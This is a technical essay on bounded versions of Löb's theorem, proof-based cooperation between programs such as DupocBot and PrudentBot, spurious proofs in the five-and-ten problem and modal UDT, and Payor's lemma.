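In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a later version of the paper in 2019. The theorem concerns a proof system S that can represent every computable function, writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations. Binary matters because a proof about DupocBot(k) has to mention k, which takes about lg k binary digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2.

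Each derivability condition now includes a bound on proof length. Under D2, proofs of φ → χ and φ with lengths a and b give a proof of χ with length a + b + c, for some constant c. For D1 and D3, Critch uses a function e to bound how much longer a proof becomes when S verifies it. In particular, S proves that if φ has a proof of length at most k, then □ₖφ has a proof of length at most e(k). Critch thought it reasonable to expect e(k) to be a constant multiple of k in practical theorem provers.

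The theorem is as follows. Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that eventually exceeds M × e(c × lg k), whatever constants M and c we choose. Suppose that

S ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k))

Then there is a threshold K such that

S ⊢ ∀k > K, p(k)

If e is linear, f has to outgrow every multiple of lg k. The functions k and √k both do, but 5 × lg k does not. The 2022 paper requires only that f exceed *some* multiple of lg k. The 2016 proof does not cover this weaker condition, but the difference does not affect the programs discussed here.

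The proof is easiest to follow when f(k) is k and e is linear. Let m be √k, rounded down.

1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) for which S proves, for every k, ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)).
2. This is a single proof of fixed length. To get the case for one particular k, we add a few lines that mention k, so each case has a proof whose length grows only like lg k.
3. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of length at most m. Together with line 2, this gives a proof of □ₘψ(k) → p(k).
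4. S can verify the supposed proof of ψ(k), so □ₘψ(k) also has a proof, whose length is at most a constant multiple of m.
5. Lines 3 and 4 give a proof of p(k). Its length is at most a multiple of √k plus a multiple of lg k, which is less than k once k is large.
6. By the hypothesis, p(k) follows. So for every large k, □ₘψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k).
7. S has now proved ψ(k) for all large k at once, again with a single proof of fixed length. Each ψ(k) therefore has a proof whose length grows like lg k, which is eventually less than m.
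8. So □ₘψ(k) holds for every large k, and by line 6, so does p(k).

The argument needs one proof that works for every k. Suppose the proof in line 7 is a million characters long. When k is 10¹⁰⁰, writing k into the proof adds only a few hundred digits, while the budget has grown far beyond a million characters.

### When two copies cooperate

Let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". The code gives □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, so f(k) = k, and the theorem implies that the two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Two copies of CupodBot(k) defect by the same argument.

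Critch extended the result to programs with different code and different budgets. Each program must search further when its opponent's code is longer, because a proof about the opponent has to include that code. If e is linear, an allowance slightly above 6ℓ² characters on top of the basic budget is enough for an opponent whose code has ℓ characters, which is about 6 million characters when ℓ is 1,000. Any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation within their basic budget plus this allowance will cooperate with each other, provided both basic budgets are above some threshold.

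The argument also tolerates some randomness. In a variant that Critch and colleagues describe, if a program proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, it cooperates with probability q. If q is 90% and the budget is large, two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

The theorem limits the length of the proof but not the time needed to find it. Searching strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order, so if both programs try the proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. The researchers expect that two DupocBots with a better search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but list this as an open problem. A better order helps only when a proof exists. Against DefectBot there is none, so the program still has to check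 every string within the length limit.

### A condition missing from the theorem

The 2016 statement requires f to grow fast enough but doesn't require S to *prove* that it does. Without that second requirement, the theorem is false. For a counterexample, suppose S is consistent and e is linear. Let f(k) be k if S has no proof of 0 = 1 of length at most k, and 0 otherwise. For every k, let p(k) be the sentence 0 = 1.

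1. Since S is consistent, f(k) is always k, which grows fast enough.
2. S proves that 0 = 1 has no proof of length at most f(k). If f(k) is k, this is true by the definition of f, and if f(k) is 0, it is true because no proof has length 0.
3. So S proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, because the first half is always false.
4. The theorem would then imply that S proves 0 = 1, but S is consistent.

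The gap in Critch's proof is at the step equivalent to line 5 above, which uses the fact that one length is less than another for every large k. The proof assumes that S can prove this fact, but S cannot prove it for this f.

In his September 2026 survey, Levine says that someone still has to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, for a specific proof system and coding. He says a "repaired cooperation argument" would then give an explicit budget at which two copies of the program cooperate. His section on cooperation explains neither phrase, but "internal domination" probably refers to this missing condition, since one function dominates another if it eventually exceeds every multiple of it. The natural repair is to have S first prove that k outgrows e(c × lg k), and then continue as before. For DupocBot, f(k) is k, so whether this growth condition holds depends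 only on how large e is.

### How large the budget must be

Even with the repair, Critch's theorem establishes only that a threshold exists. Levine poses the general question as an open problem: given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of φ need? Designers could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to set their programs' budgets. He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

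Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem for one system, S, which is PA with two extra constants, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one of these is 0 and the other is 1. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Critch assumed that verifying a proof takes a proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that S itself can prove this bound. This is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is a power of lg k, and k eventually outgrows every such power.

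But it may take a very large k. Even with every constant set to 1, (lg k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k passes about 3 × 10³². The real threshold could be much lower, since this figure comes from a generous upper bound. Duclaux and colleagues do not calculate a threshold, so Levine's question about the budget is still open.

They checked all their results in Lean 4. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of which prove the bound on verifying proofs. In the 2014 paper, where proofs have no length limit, the corresponding fact was a standard condition that needed no new proof. AI agents wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every step, so a reader mainly has to trust an existing logic library and ten definitions. The formalisation settles 69 of the 78 matches among twelve programs, counting each program's match against a copy of itself.

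### DupocBot against CupodBot

Without a limit on proof length, GL settles this match in a few lines. Let x stand for "DupocBot cooperates" and y for "CupodBot cooperates". The rules are x ↔ □y and y ↔ ¬□¬x.

| World | DupocBot cooperates | CupodBot cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, written (D, C). Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for large budgets but could not prove it. The programs are mirror images, so they would have to make opposite moves if the proof system treated cooperation and defection alike. DupocBot is unexploitable, which rules out (C, D) and would leave only (D, C). But the proof system might represent cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, and a proof that a program returns 0 could be slightly shorter than a proof that its mirror image returns 1. For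 some budget, one search would then succeed while the other failed.

Duclaux and colleagues designed S to prevent this. Its axiom does not specify which constant is 0 and which is 1.

1. If we swap the two constants throughout a proof in S, the result is another proof of the same length.
2. If we swap cooperation and defection throughout DupocBot(k), including in the sentence it tries to prove, we get CupodBot(k).
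3. The swap therefore turns the match between DupocBot and CupodBot into the same match with the players in reverse order, and it also reverses each move. So CupodBot makes the opposite move to DupocBot.
4. The outcome is either (C, D) or (D, C), and DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So the outcome is (D, C).

One difficulty is that sentences refer to programs by their code numbers, which do not change when we swap the constants. Duclaux and colleagues solved this by naming each program with an expression that contains the constants, so swapping them turns the program's name into the name of that program's mirror image.

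This result holds for every budget k because it compares two lengths without estimating them. But it depends on the symmetry of S. The 2022 problem concerned extensions of PA in general, and other systems may lack that symmetry.

### An incorrect example

Critch and colleagues also introduced DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise they marked as easy, they stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that this is wrong for large budgets.

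DIMCID searches for a proof that if it does not defect, the opponent defects, which is equivalent to proving that at least one of them defects.

1. A proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with the addition of a few symbols.
2. So if p has a proof that leaves room for those symbols, DIMCID finds a proof of "p or q" and defects, which makes p true.
3. By the bounded theorem, p is true whenever k is large enough.

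The argument doesn't use q, so with a large enough budget DIMCID defects against any opponent. Löb's theorem gives the same result when proof length is unlimited, so the mistake had nothing to do with budgets. The correction also settles another of the 2022 problems by showing that DupocBot defects against DIMCID. S proves only true sentences, so it cannot prove that DIMCID will cooperate.

### Why it is hard to certify a failed search

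In these proofs of cooperation, each program acts because a proof search succeeds. Another program can confirm that the search succeeded by checking the proof it found, but a failed search produces no such proof to check.

A search with budget k can fail without S being able to prove the failure within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

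1. Suppose AntiBot finds a proof that it will defect. Then it cooperates, so S has proved something false. This is impossible because S is sound.
2. So the search fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. If S could prove within k symbols that the search fails and AntiBot therefore defects, AntiBot would have found that proof, which contradicts line 2.

S can still prove that AntiBot defects, by checking every string of up to k symbols, but that proof must be longer than k symbols. The statement that AntiBot defects is a finite counterpart of Gödel's unprovable sentence.

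A match that depends on a failed search raises the same problem. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot(k), the search must fail, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will also cooperate if S can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

The proof system S can easily refute the sentence "DupocBot's code is exactly CupodBot's". But to prove that this sentence has no proof of length k, S must also prove that its own proofs of about that length don't contradict each other.

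By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S cannot prove its own consistency. But for any particular n, S can prove by a finite check that no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction. Call this sentence Con(n). The question is then how long its shortest proof is. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that it has at least nᵋ symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols exists.

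"About" here allows an excess that grows only like the square of lg n. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if DupocBot finds the proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, then S has a proof of Con(n) this short. The outcome is (C, C) if DupocBot's search succeeds. If the shortest proof of Con(n) always needed 2n symbols, the search would fail and the outcome would be (D, C).

The same uncertainty can separate programs that GL treats as identical. CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, is equivalent to FairBot when proofs can be any length. With a large enough limit on proof length, it still cooperates with itself and with DupocBot. DupocBot's match against CupodBot has a known outcome, but CIMCIC's could be mutual cooperation, mutual defection or defection by CIMCIC alone. The symmetry argument does not apply to CIMCIC's match because CupodBot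 is the mirror image of DupocBot, not of CIMCIC.

### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that runs the cooperation check and the DefectBot check in S, each with a budget of k symbols. The program always halts, but its behaviour depends partly on the open question. The table gives its outcomes for large k, with PrudentBot's move first. The last column is for the original PrudentBot, with FairBot in place of DupocBot.

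| Opponent | If S cannot certify the failed searches within k symbols | If it can | With no limit on proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| DupocBot | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, D | C, C | C, C |

To cooperate with DupocBot, PrudentBot must prove that DupocBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and both bots search with the same budget k. The original PrudentBot used PA+1 for this proof. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program with a budget has no stronger system to move to and can only search further.

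A larger budget for the DefectBot check alone would be enough. Let this budget be K, while the cooperation check keeps the budget k. If K is large enough, S can prove for every k that DupocBot passes the DefectBot check:

1. If DupocBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, S can show this by going through every string of up to k symbols, and K leaves room for that proof.
2. If the search succeeds, S is inconsistent, because it also proves that DefectBot defects. An inconsistent S has a short proof of anything, including the sentence that DupocBot defects against DefectBot.

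PrudentBot's search with budget K therefore succeeds in both cases, and S can prove this without first proving its own consistency. The cooperation check is self-fulfilling, so Critch's theorem applies to it. The same reasoning works for two copies of PrudentBot.

The 2014 claim is therefore right about PrudentBot's matches with itself and with DupocBot, if "the right parameters" can include two very different budgets. The number of strings to check grows exponentially with k, so K may have to be exponentially larger than k unless S has shorter proofs of its consistency up to a given length. When the two budgets are equal, nobody knows whether two PrudentBots cooperate.

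A short calculation in GL gives the outcome of any match between modal agents, but no comparable method exists for bounded proofs. Critch and colleagues list two open problems, developing a version of GL that tracks proof lengths and writing software that reports the length each search needs. Until someone solves these, each bounded match needs its own argument.

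## Provability used in place of "what would happen if"

In support of using GL, Barasz and colleagues wrote that cooperation depends on questions such as what the other player would do if I did this, and that provability supplies "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something false were true.

FairBot and PrudentBot hardly test this claim, because neither evaluates what would happen if it made a different move. PrudentBot does check how its opponent plays against DefectBot, but the opponent's code determines that result even if nobody ever runs the match. An agent that compares its own options has to evaluate what would happen if it took each one, and provability can then give it a bad answer.

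### Ranking actions by proof

Suppose a program U computes a payoff and runs the agent's program A along the way. A has the source code of both. For each action a, it looks for a payoff u such that PA proves

A = a → U = u

It then takes the action with the highest payoff. Slepnev proposed this design as a logical model of updateless decision theory. Nobody has to tell the agent which parts of U depend on its action. If U contains a copy of A in different code, or a prediction of A's action, the agent can discover this by proof.

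The arrow is the material conditional of ordinary logic, which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. A takes only one action, so for every other action the first half is false and the conditional is true whatever u is. If A takes $5, then "if A takes $10, the payoff is 0" and "if A takes $10, the payoff is a million" are both true. Once PA proves that A will not take $10, it proves both conditionals. Researchers call such a proof spurious when the agent relies on it to judge an action.

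### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. U pays 5 if A takes 5 and 10 if A takes 10. The agent takes 10 by default, but takes 5 if it finds a proof that 5 pays more. It is enough to consider one sentence that would count as such a proof. Let φ be

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)

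The agent takes 5 if PA proves φ, and otherwise takes 10.

1. Suppose PA proves φ. Then by its code, A takes 5.
2. By U's code, the payoff is 5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. A does not take 10, so the second half of φ is true as well.
4. PA can carry out lines 1 to 3, so ⊢ □φ → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ φ.
6. A finds the proof and takes 5.

Nothing has gone wrong in the logic. PA is sound and φ is true, but it is true because the agent acts on it.

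FairBot cooperates with itself by the same mechanism. Since taking 10 yields 10, "if A takes 10, the payoff is 0" amounts to "A does not take 10". So φ is equivalent to "A takes 5", and the agent takes 5 if and only if it can prove that it will. With p for "A takes 5", this is p ↔ □p, the equation for FairBot against itself. Löb's theorem makes p true in both cases, but here p is the worse option. The agent still takes 5 when its proof search is limited, if the limit is large enough.

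### Whether the example is rigged

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such an agent is hard-coded to look for a proof of an arbitrary sentence, and that the argument confuses "PA proves this" with "the agent's search finds a proof of this". Demski and Garrabrant partly concede the first point. The agent takes 5 because that is the action a proof triggers. An agent that accepts any proofs about payoffs, and tries short ones first, takes 10, because U is so simple that the genuine proofs are short. But if we rewrite U to give the same payoffs but be harder to analyse, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, and the shortest proof is then spurious.

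The second point is fair, and *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the search matters. The paper's agent goes through the possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves. Suppose it tries 0 first for the $10 note and 5 first for the $5 note.

1. Suppose PA proves that A does not take 10.
2. Then PA proves "if A takes 10, the payoff is 0", so the agent records 0 for that action.
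3. It records 5 for the other action, because U's code provides a proof and the agent tries 5 first.
4. So A takes 5, and does not take 10.
5. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that A does not take 10.

This agent applies the same rule to both notes and doesn't look for any special sentence. If it had tried 10 first for the $10 note, it would have taken the $10.

A malicious proof searcher can also mislead an agent by giving it a spurious but valid proof. After Fallenstein pointed out this danger, Slepnev (2012) constructed an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, in which the agent receives a proof, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid.

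### Taking any action you have ruled out

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these problems with Slepnev, suggested that an agent should immediately take any action it can prove it will not take. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built this rule into an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. The agent uses it to find out whether PA proves a given sentence, with no limit on length. Slepnev's earlier version had needed a limit, and nothing in the decision problem determined what the limit should be. The new agent works as follows:

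1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u. If some action has none, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Researchers call the first step "playing chicken with the universe". In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of φ together with U's code would show that A does not take 10. The agent would then take an action PA had ruled out, so PA would have proved a false statement. PA is sound, so no such proof exists, and the agent takes 10.

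Slepnev applied the design to Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent takes either the second box or both. In Slepnev's program, the predictor runs A.

1. From U's code, PA proves that taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000.
2. Suppose PA also proved some other payoff, say 42 for taking one box. Then it would prove that A does not take one box.
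3. By its first step, A would take an action that PA had ruled out. Since PA is sound, this cannot happen.
4. So A finds only the payoffs in line 1, and takes one box.

Trying the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only search order that guarantees agents like Benson-Tilsen's will take the best action whatever the payoffs are. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule. Benson-Tilsen was still uneasy about it because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also found it unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule, which is the tiling question.

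### Modal UDT

cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, restates the design in GL; cousin_it is Slepnev's forum name. In the version that Fallenstein used, which became known as modal UDT, the agent starts with the best outcome and asks of each action in turn whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It takes the first action for which the answer is yes. If none is, it moves to the next-best outcome, and if every search fails it takes a default action.

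The formulas for the agent mention the outcome only inside boxes, because the agent reasons about U and cannot run it. The formulas for U may mention the agent's action outside boxes, because U can run the agent. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that the fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one result, as it does for matches between modal agents.

Suppose modal UDT faces the five-and-ten problem and considers the $5 note first. Let p stand for "the agent takes 10".

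1. It asks whether PA proves "if I take 5, I get 10". Since taking 5 pays 5, this sentence is equivalent to p. If PA proves p, the agent takes 5.
2. Otherwise it asks whether PA proves "if I take 10, I get 10". PA does, so the agent takes 10.

For the repaired agent, p ↔ ¬□p, which is the equation for Gödel's sentence. The agent therefore takes 10, but PA cannot prove that it will. The misled agent had Henkin's equation, p ↔ □p, instead.

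The agent no longer needs a separate first step because the search order has the same effect. If PA proved that the agent would not take an action, it would also prove that taking it leads to the best outcome.

Slepnev at first said spurious proofs were impossible for this agent, but Fallenstein corrected him in a comment on the post. If the agent considers the $10 note first, it takes the note at once, and PA proves that it does. PA therefore also proves "if I take 5, I get 10", which is spurious but harmless. The accurate claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

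### When modal UDT does as well as possible

Fallenstein proved an optimality result for modal UDT in 2014. It applies to problems that GL formulas can describe and that have finitely many actions and outcomes, if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein called such problems provably extensional. A problem is provably extensional whenever its formulas mention the agent's action only outside boxes, so that U runs the agent but does not predict it by proof.

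For each such problem, there is a true sentence θ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA plus θ. In the proof of this result, θ states which outcome each action leads to.

1. PA plus θ proves that some action leads to the best achievable outcome.
2. Suppose it also proved that some action leads to a better outcome than that. The agent would take that action, and because PA plus θ is sound, it would get the better outcome. But no agent can.
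3. So the first proof the agent finds is for the best achievable outcome. By soundness, that is the outcome it gets.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because θ is the answer to the problem. Christiano suggested a stronger version that removes most of this objection. Modal UDT does as well as possible if it uses PA+n with a large enough n, so the designers do not need a special axiom for each problem. This works because values on the chain of worlds eventually settle, and PA+n excludes the worlds below n.

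For example, suppose action 1 gets the better outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 gets it otherwise. A calculation on the chain shows that modal UDT with PA takes action 2. With PA+1, it can prove that action 1 gets the better outcome, so it takes action 1.

No single n is enough for every problem. Following an informal argument by the forum user drnickbone, Fallenstein showed how to build an "evil" problem for any given modal decision theory. An agent gets the best outcome in this problem if it takes a different action from the one that theory would take in the same problem. The problem is still provably extensional, because the outcome depends only on the agent's action. The theory itself gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes the other action gets the best. Modal UDT with a larger n also succeeds, but another evil problem can be built for it.

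### Problems that predict the agent

The result does not extend to problems that reward an agent for what PA can prove about it, as TrollBot does. LaVictoire and Herreshoff found a simple pair. In the first problem, an agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it goes left. In the second, PA must prove that it goes right. A program that always goes left succeeds in the first, and one that always goes right succeeds in the second. No modal decision theory succeeds in both:

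1. A modal decision theory refers to the problem only inside boxes, and every boxed formula is true at world 0. So at world 0 it takes the same action in both problems.
2. PA proves only what is true at every world, so it cannot prove that the agent goes left in one problem and right in the other.

Fallenstein found a more troubling failure in a variant of the five-and-ten problem. Action 2 always gets the middle outcome. Action 1 gets the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent will not take action 1, in which case it gets the worst. PA never proves this about an agent that takes action 1, so any such agent gets the best outcome. Modal UDT with PA takes action 2 instead and gets only the middle outcome.

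| World | PA proves "not action 1" | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 1 | worst |
| 1 | false | 2 | middle |
| 2 | false | 2 | middle |
| 3 | false | 2 | middle |

The only world where the agent takes action 1 is world 0, where PA counts as proving everything. There, action 1 gets the worst outcome, so "if I take action 1, I get the worst outcome" is true at every world, and PA proves it. PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1, so the proof is not spurious in the earlier sense. Each action has exactly one provable outcome, so the agent's reasoning contains no sign that anything is wrong.

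Moving the agent to PA+1 solves this problem, but the same problem can be written with PA+1 in place of PA. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an agent that moves to a stronger theory after each failed search. If the environment predicts the agent using a theory stronger than any the agent uses, a program that always takes the same action can still do better than the agent. To justify that action, the agent would have to prove that the predictor's theory is consistent.

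### Is the arrow to blame?

The problem in these results arguably comes from the logic. People don't ordinarily count "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" as true merely because they are about to take the $5. The mistake also disappears if the agent never has to compare actions. Fallenstein's 2013 workshop note, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, observes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent is immune because it needs only a proof that the action it takes leads to the goal, and for that action the first half of the conditional is true. An agent that accepts any payoff of at least 7 is immune for the same reason. An agent that leaves a default action only for something provably better can still make the mistake, since it must also prove what the default would have paid.

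One way to replace the arrow is to have the agent edit U, writing 5 or 10 where U runs A, and compute the result. This solves the five-and-ten problem. In Newcomb's problem, though, U runs A twice, once to fill the box and once to pay out. If the agent edits only the second run, the prediction stays fixed, and taking both boxes looks better by $1,000 whatever the prediction was. The agent therefore takes both and gets $1,000. To get the million, it has to edit both runs, so someone must first decide which parts of the world count as the agent. Slepnev's conditional doesn't require that decision, which Demski named as one of its attractions.

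On the other reading, the logic exposed a difficulty that was already there. An agent that uses conditional probabilities instead of material conditionals still has a problem. If it is certain that it will take $5, its expected payoff given that it takes $10 is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same problem in agents built on logical induction and treats spurious proofs as another form of it. The usual remedy for these agents is to take each action at random occasionally, which is the counterpart of Nesov's rule.

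Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why a little randomness or doubt is not enough. First, suppose you almost always take the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged your brain. You then expect the right path to go badly, because you would be insane, so you keep left. Modal UDT makes the same error in Fallenstein's variant, where it judges action 1 by the one world in which PA proves a contradiction. The second reason involves a security guard whose employer can read the guard's source code. The employer might not punish a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, but would fire a guard with a settled policy of stealing, so the guard would learn the wrong lesson about the policy from the experiments.

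The self-fulfilling proof does come from the arrow, since it needs a conditional that is true whenever its first half is false. But replacing the arrow doesn't settle what else to hold fixed when an agent considers acting differently, and neither does provability. Barasz and colleagues' phrase fits a program that checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, but it is too strong for an agent choosing between its own actions.

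## Cooperation with weaker assumptions or with simulation

The trouble with material conditionals does not affect cooperation between FairBots, but the usual proof that they cooperate relies on Löb's theorem, whose own proof uses all three derivability conditions and a specially constructed self-referential sentence. Researchers have since found two ways to get cooperation between agents with less logic, one that replaces Löb's theorem with a simpler lemma and one that replaces proofs with simulation.

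### Payor's lemma

Critch published the lemma in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023) and credited it to James Payor. If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The whole proof is:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by D1 and D2 from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), by D1 from line 4.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

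The lemma's proof does not use D3, the step from □x to □□x, and needs no extra sentence like Löb's ψ. Critch estimates that a cooperation proof takes about 6 lines using the lemma and about 18 if it first proves Löb's theorem. Some self-reference remains, because x is usually a sentence about programs that reason about their own code.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) explains the lemma with a group of people, where x is "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy if verifying that everyone will cooperate would make everyone cooperate (□x → x). The lemma's hypothesis is that the group cooperates if it has verified that it is trustworthy.

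This is a stronger hypothesis than Löb's. Lines 2 to 4 derive □x → x from it, but the converse derivation requires Löb's axiom. The lemma therefore assumes more about the programs than Löb's theorem does, although it assumes less about the box.

### Programs built on the lemma

Critch's theorem is about three programs, each with its own proof system containing PA. Let E be the sentence that all three cooperate, and let □E mean that all three systems prove E. Each program cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. Together the three rules give □(□E → E) → E, so by Payor's lemma all three cooperate. The same argument works for any number of programs.

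*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* studies a two-player version. Its "Payorian FairBot" cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that if its own cooperation is provable, then its opponent cooperates. When two of these bots meet, the rules are A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A), where A and B are the statements that the first and second player cooperate.

1. ⊢ □A → □(□B → A), for the same reason as line 2 of the lemma.
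2. ⊢ □A → B, by B's rule.
3. ⊢ □(□A → B), by D1.
4. ⊢ A, by A's rule.

Swapping A and B gives ⊢ B. The post compares this to one player imagining the other, who imagines the first. The regress ends there because the imagined opponent already has a proof that the first player cooperates. On a tree of possible worlds, ruling out defection takes two levels, while the post's author needed four for the original FairBot.

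A comment under Critch's post explains why this program is unexploitable. A is equivalent to a boxed formula, so by D3, A implies □A, and likewise □A implies □□A. If the program cooperates, PA therefore proves both □A and □A → B, and hence B. If PA is sound, the opponent cooperates.

This argument also shows that A implies □B. Conversely, □B implies □(□A → B), which is equivalent to A, so Payor's condition reduces to FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B. If the box means provability in PA, Critch's group rule for two players also reduces to FairBot's. The lemma gives a simpler proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, but not a program that plays differently.

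*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) gives another short argument. Suppose A ↔ □(A → B), which is CIMCIC's rule, and □A → B, which is half of FairBot's. A again implies □A, and □A implies B, so PA proves A → B. Therefore A holds, PA proves A, and B holds. This argument uses D3 but not Löb's theorem. It requires knowing that A cooperates only when it has a proof, which the post names as a flaw. A later note adds that the constructions might be closer to Löb's theorem than they had seemed.

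### Where the weaker assumptions leave a gap

Critch's group rule lets the players use different proof systems, but then a defector can sometimes exploit it. Suppose A uses PA+1, and its opponent is supposed to use PA but is actually DefectBot.

1. PA refutes E, the sentence that both players cooperate.
2. PA+1 therefore proves that PA does not prove E.
3. □E means that both systems prove E, so PA+1 proves that □E is false.
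4. PA+1 then proves □E → E, because the first half is false.
5. A cooperates, and DefectBot defects.

A reader commenting on Critch's post raised a related worry, that an agent would cooperate if it could prove there was no argument for mutual cooperation. The reply was that a system can never prove that it has no proof of something. This is correct when every player uses the same system, because Löb's theorem then guarantees that PA proves □E → E only if it proves E. But a stronger system can prove that a weaker one has no such proof. So proving cooperation doesn't require Löb's theorem, though the guarantee against exploitation still depends on it.

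It is also hard to build a Payorian PrudentBot. Comments on the Kripke-frame post propose adding a second check, that the opponent defects if the program's own defection is provable, but then report that the resulting program can't cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects only if PA does not prove that the program cooperates. The second check therefore requires PA to prove that it can't prove both the program's defection and its cooperation, which amounts to proving PA consistent.

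Running the second check in PA+1, as PrudentBot does, allows the program to cooperate with FairBot, but it then cooperates with CooperateBot too. CooperateBot never defects, so the second check requires only a proof in PA+1 that PA does not prove the program's defection. If the program provably cooperates, PA+1 can prove this, and the check succeeds. The equations have only one solution, so the program does cooperate. The conditional in the second check is true because its first half is false, as in the five-and-ten problem.

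### Belief in place of proof

The lemma is most interesting when the box means something other than provability. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) notes that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, meaning any logic whose box obeys the counterparts of D1 and D2. So it would also apply to a group whose members know every theorem and can draw simple inferences, but do not always know what they know.

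Now let □φ mean "the agent's probability for φ is at least 99%". D2 fails for this box because small doubts about φ → χ and φ can add up. But the lemma uses D2 only at line 2, where the conditional is a theorem. For that step, it is enough that the agent never gives the conclusion of such a conditional a lower probability than its premise.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) proves a version of the lemma from assumptions of this kind, though its author was not yet convinced they were reasonable. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic* also claims a version for the system in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, with its small margin of error. The post's author later called its framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its core intuitions.

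Even if these versions are correct, Critch's rule is not safe for such an agent. Under the rule, the agent cooperates if it is at least 99% sure of the sentence "if we are both at least 99% sure that we will both cooperate, then we will". Two agents with this rule cooperate by the lemma. But suppose one of them meets DefectBot and knows it:

1. The agent is certain that the two players will not both cooperate, so its probability for mutual cooperation is 0.
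2. It is certain that this probability is below 99%.
3. It is therefore certain of the sentence in the rule, because the first half is false.
4. So it cooperates, and DefectBot exploits it.

An agent that uses provability in PA stops at line 2, because PA cannot prove that mutual cooperation is unprovable. The probabilistic agent gets past line 2 for the same reason it escapes the Löbian obstacle.

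The two-player rule does not help much. Against DefectBot, the agent cooperates if and only if it is at least 99% sure that its probability of cooperating is below 99%. A probability below 99% would make the agent certain that it will cooperate, and one above 99% would make it certain that it won't. The only stable value is exactly 99%, so the agent is nearly certain that it will cooperate with a known defector.

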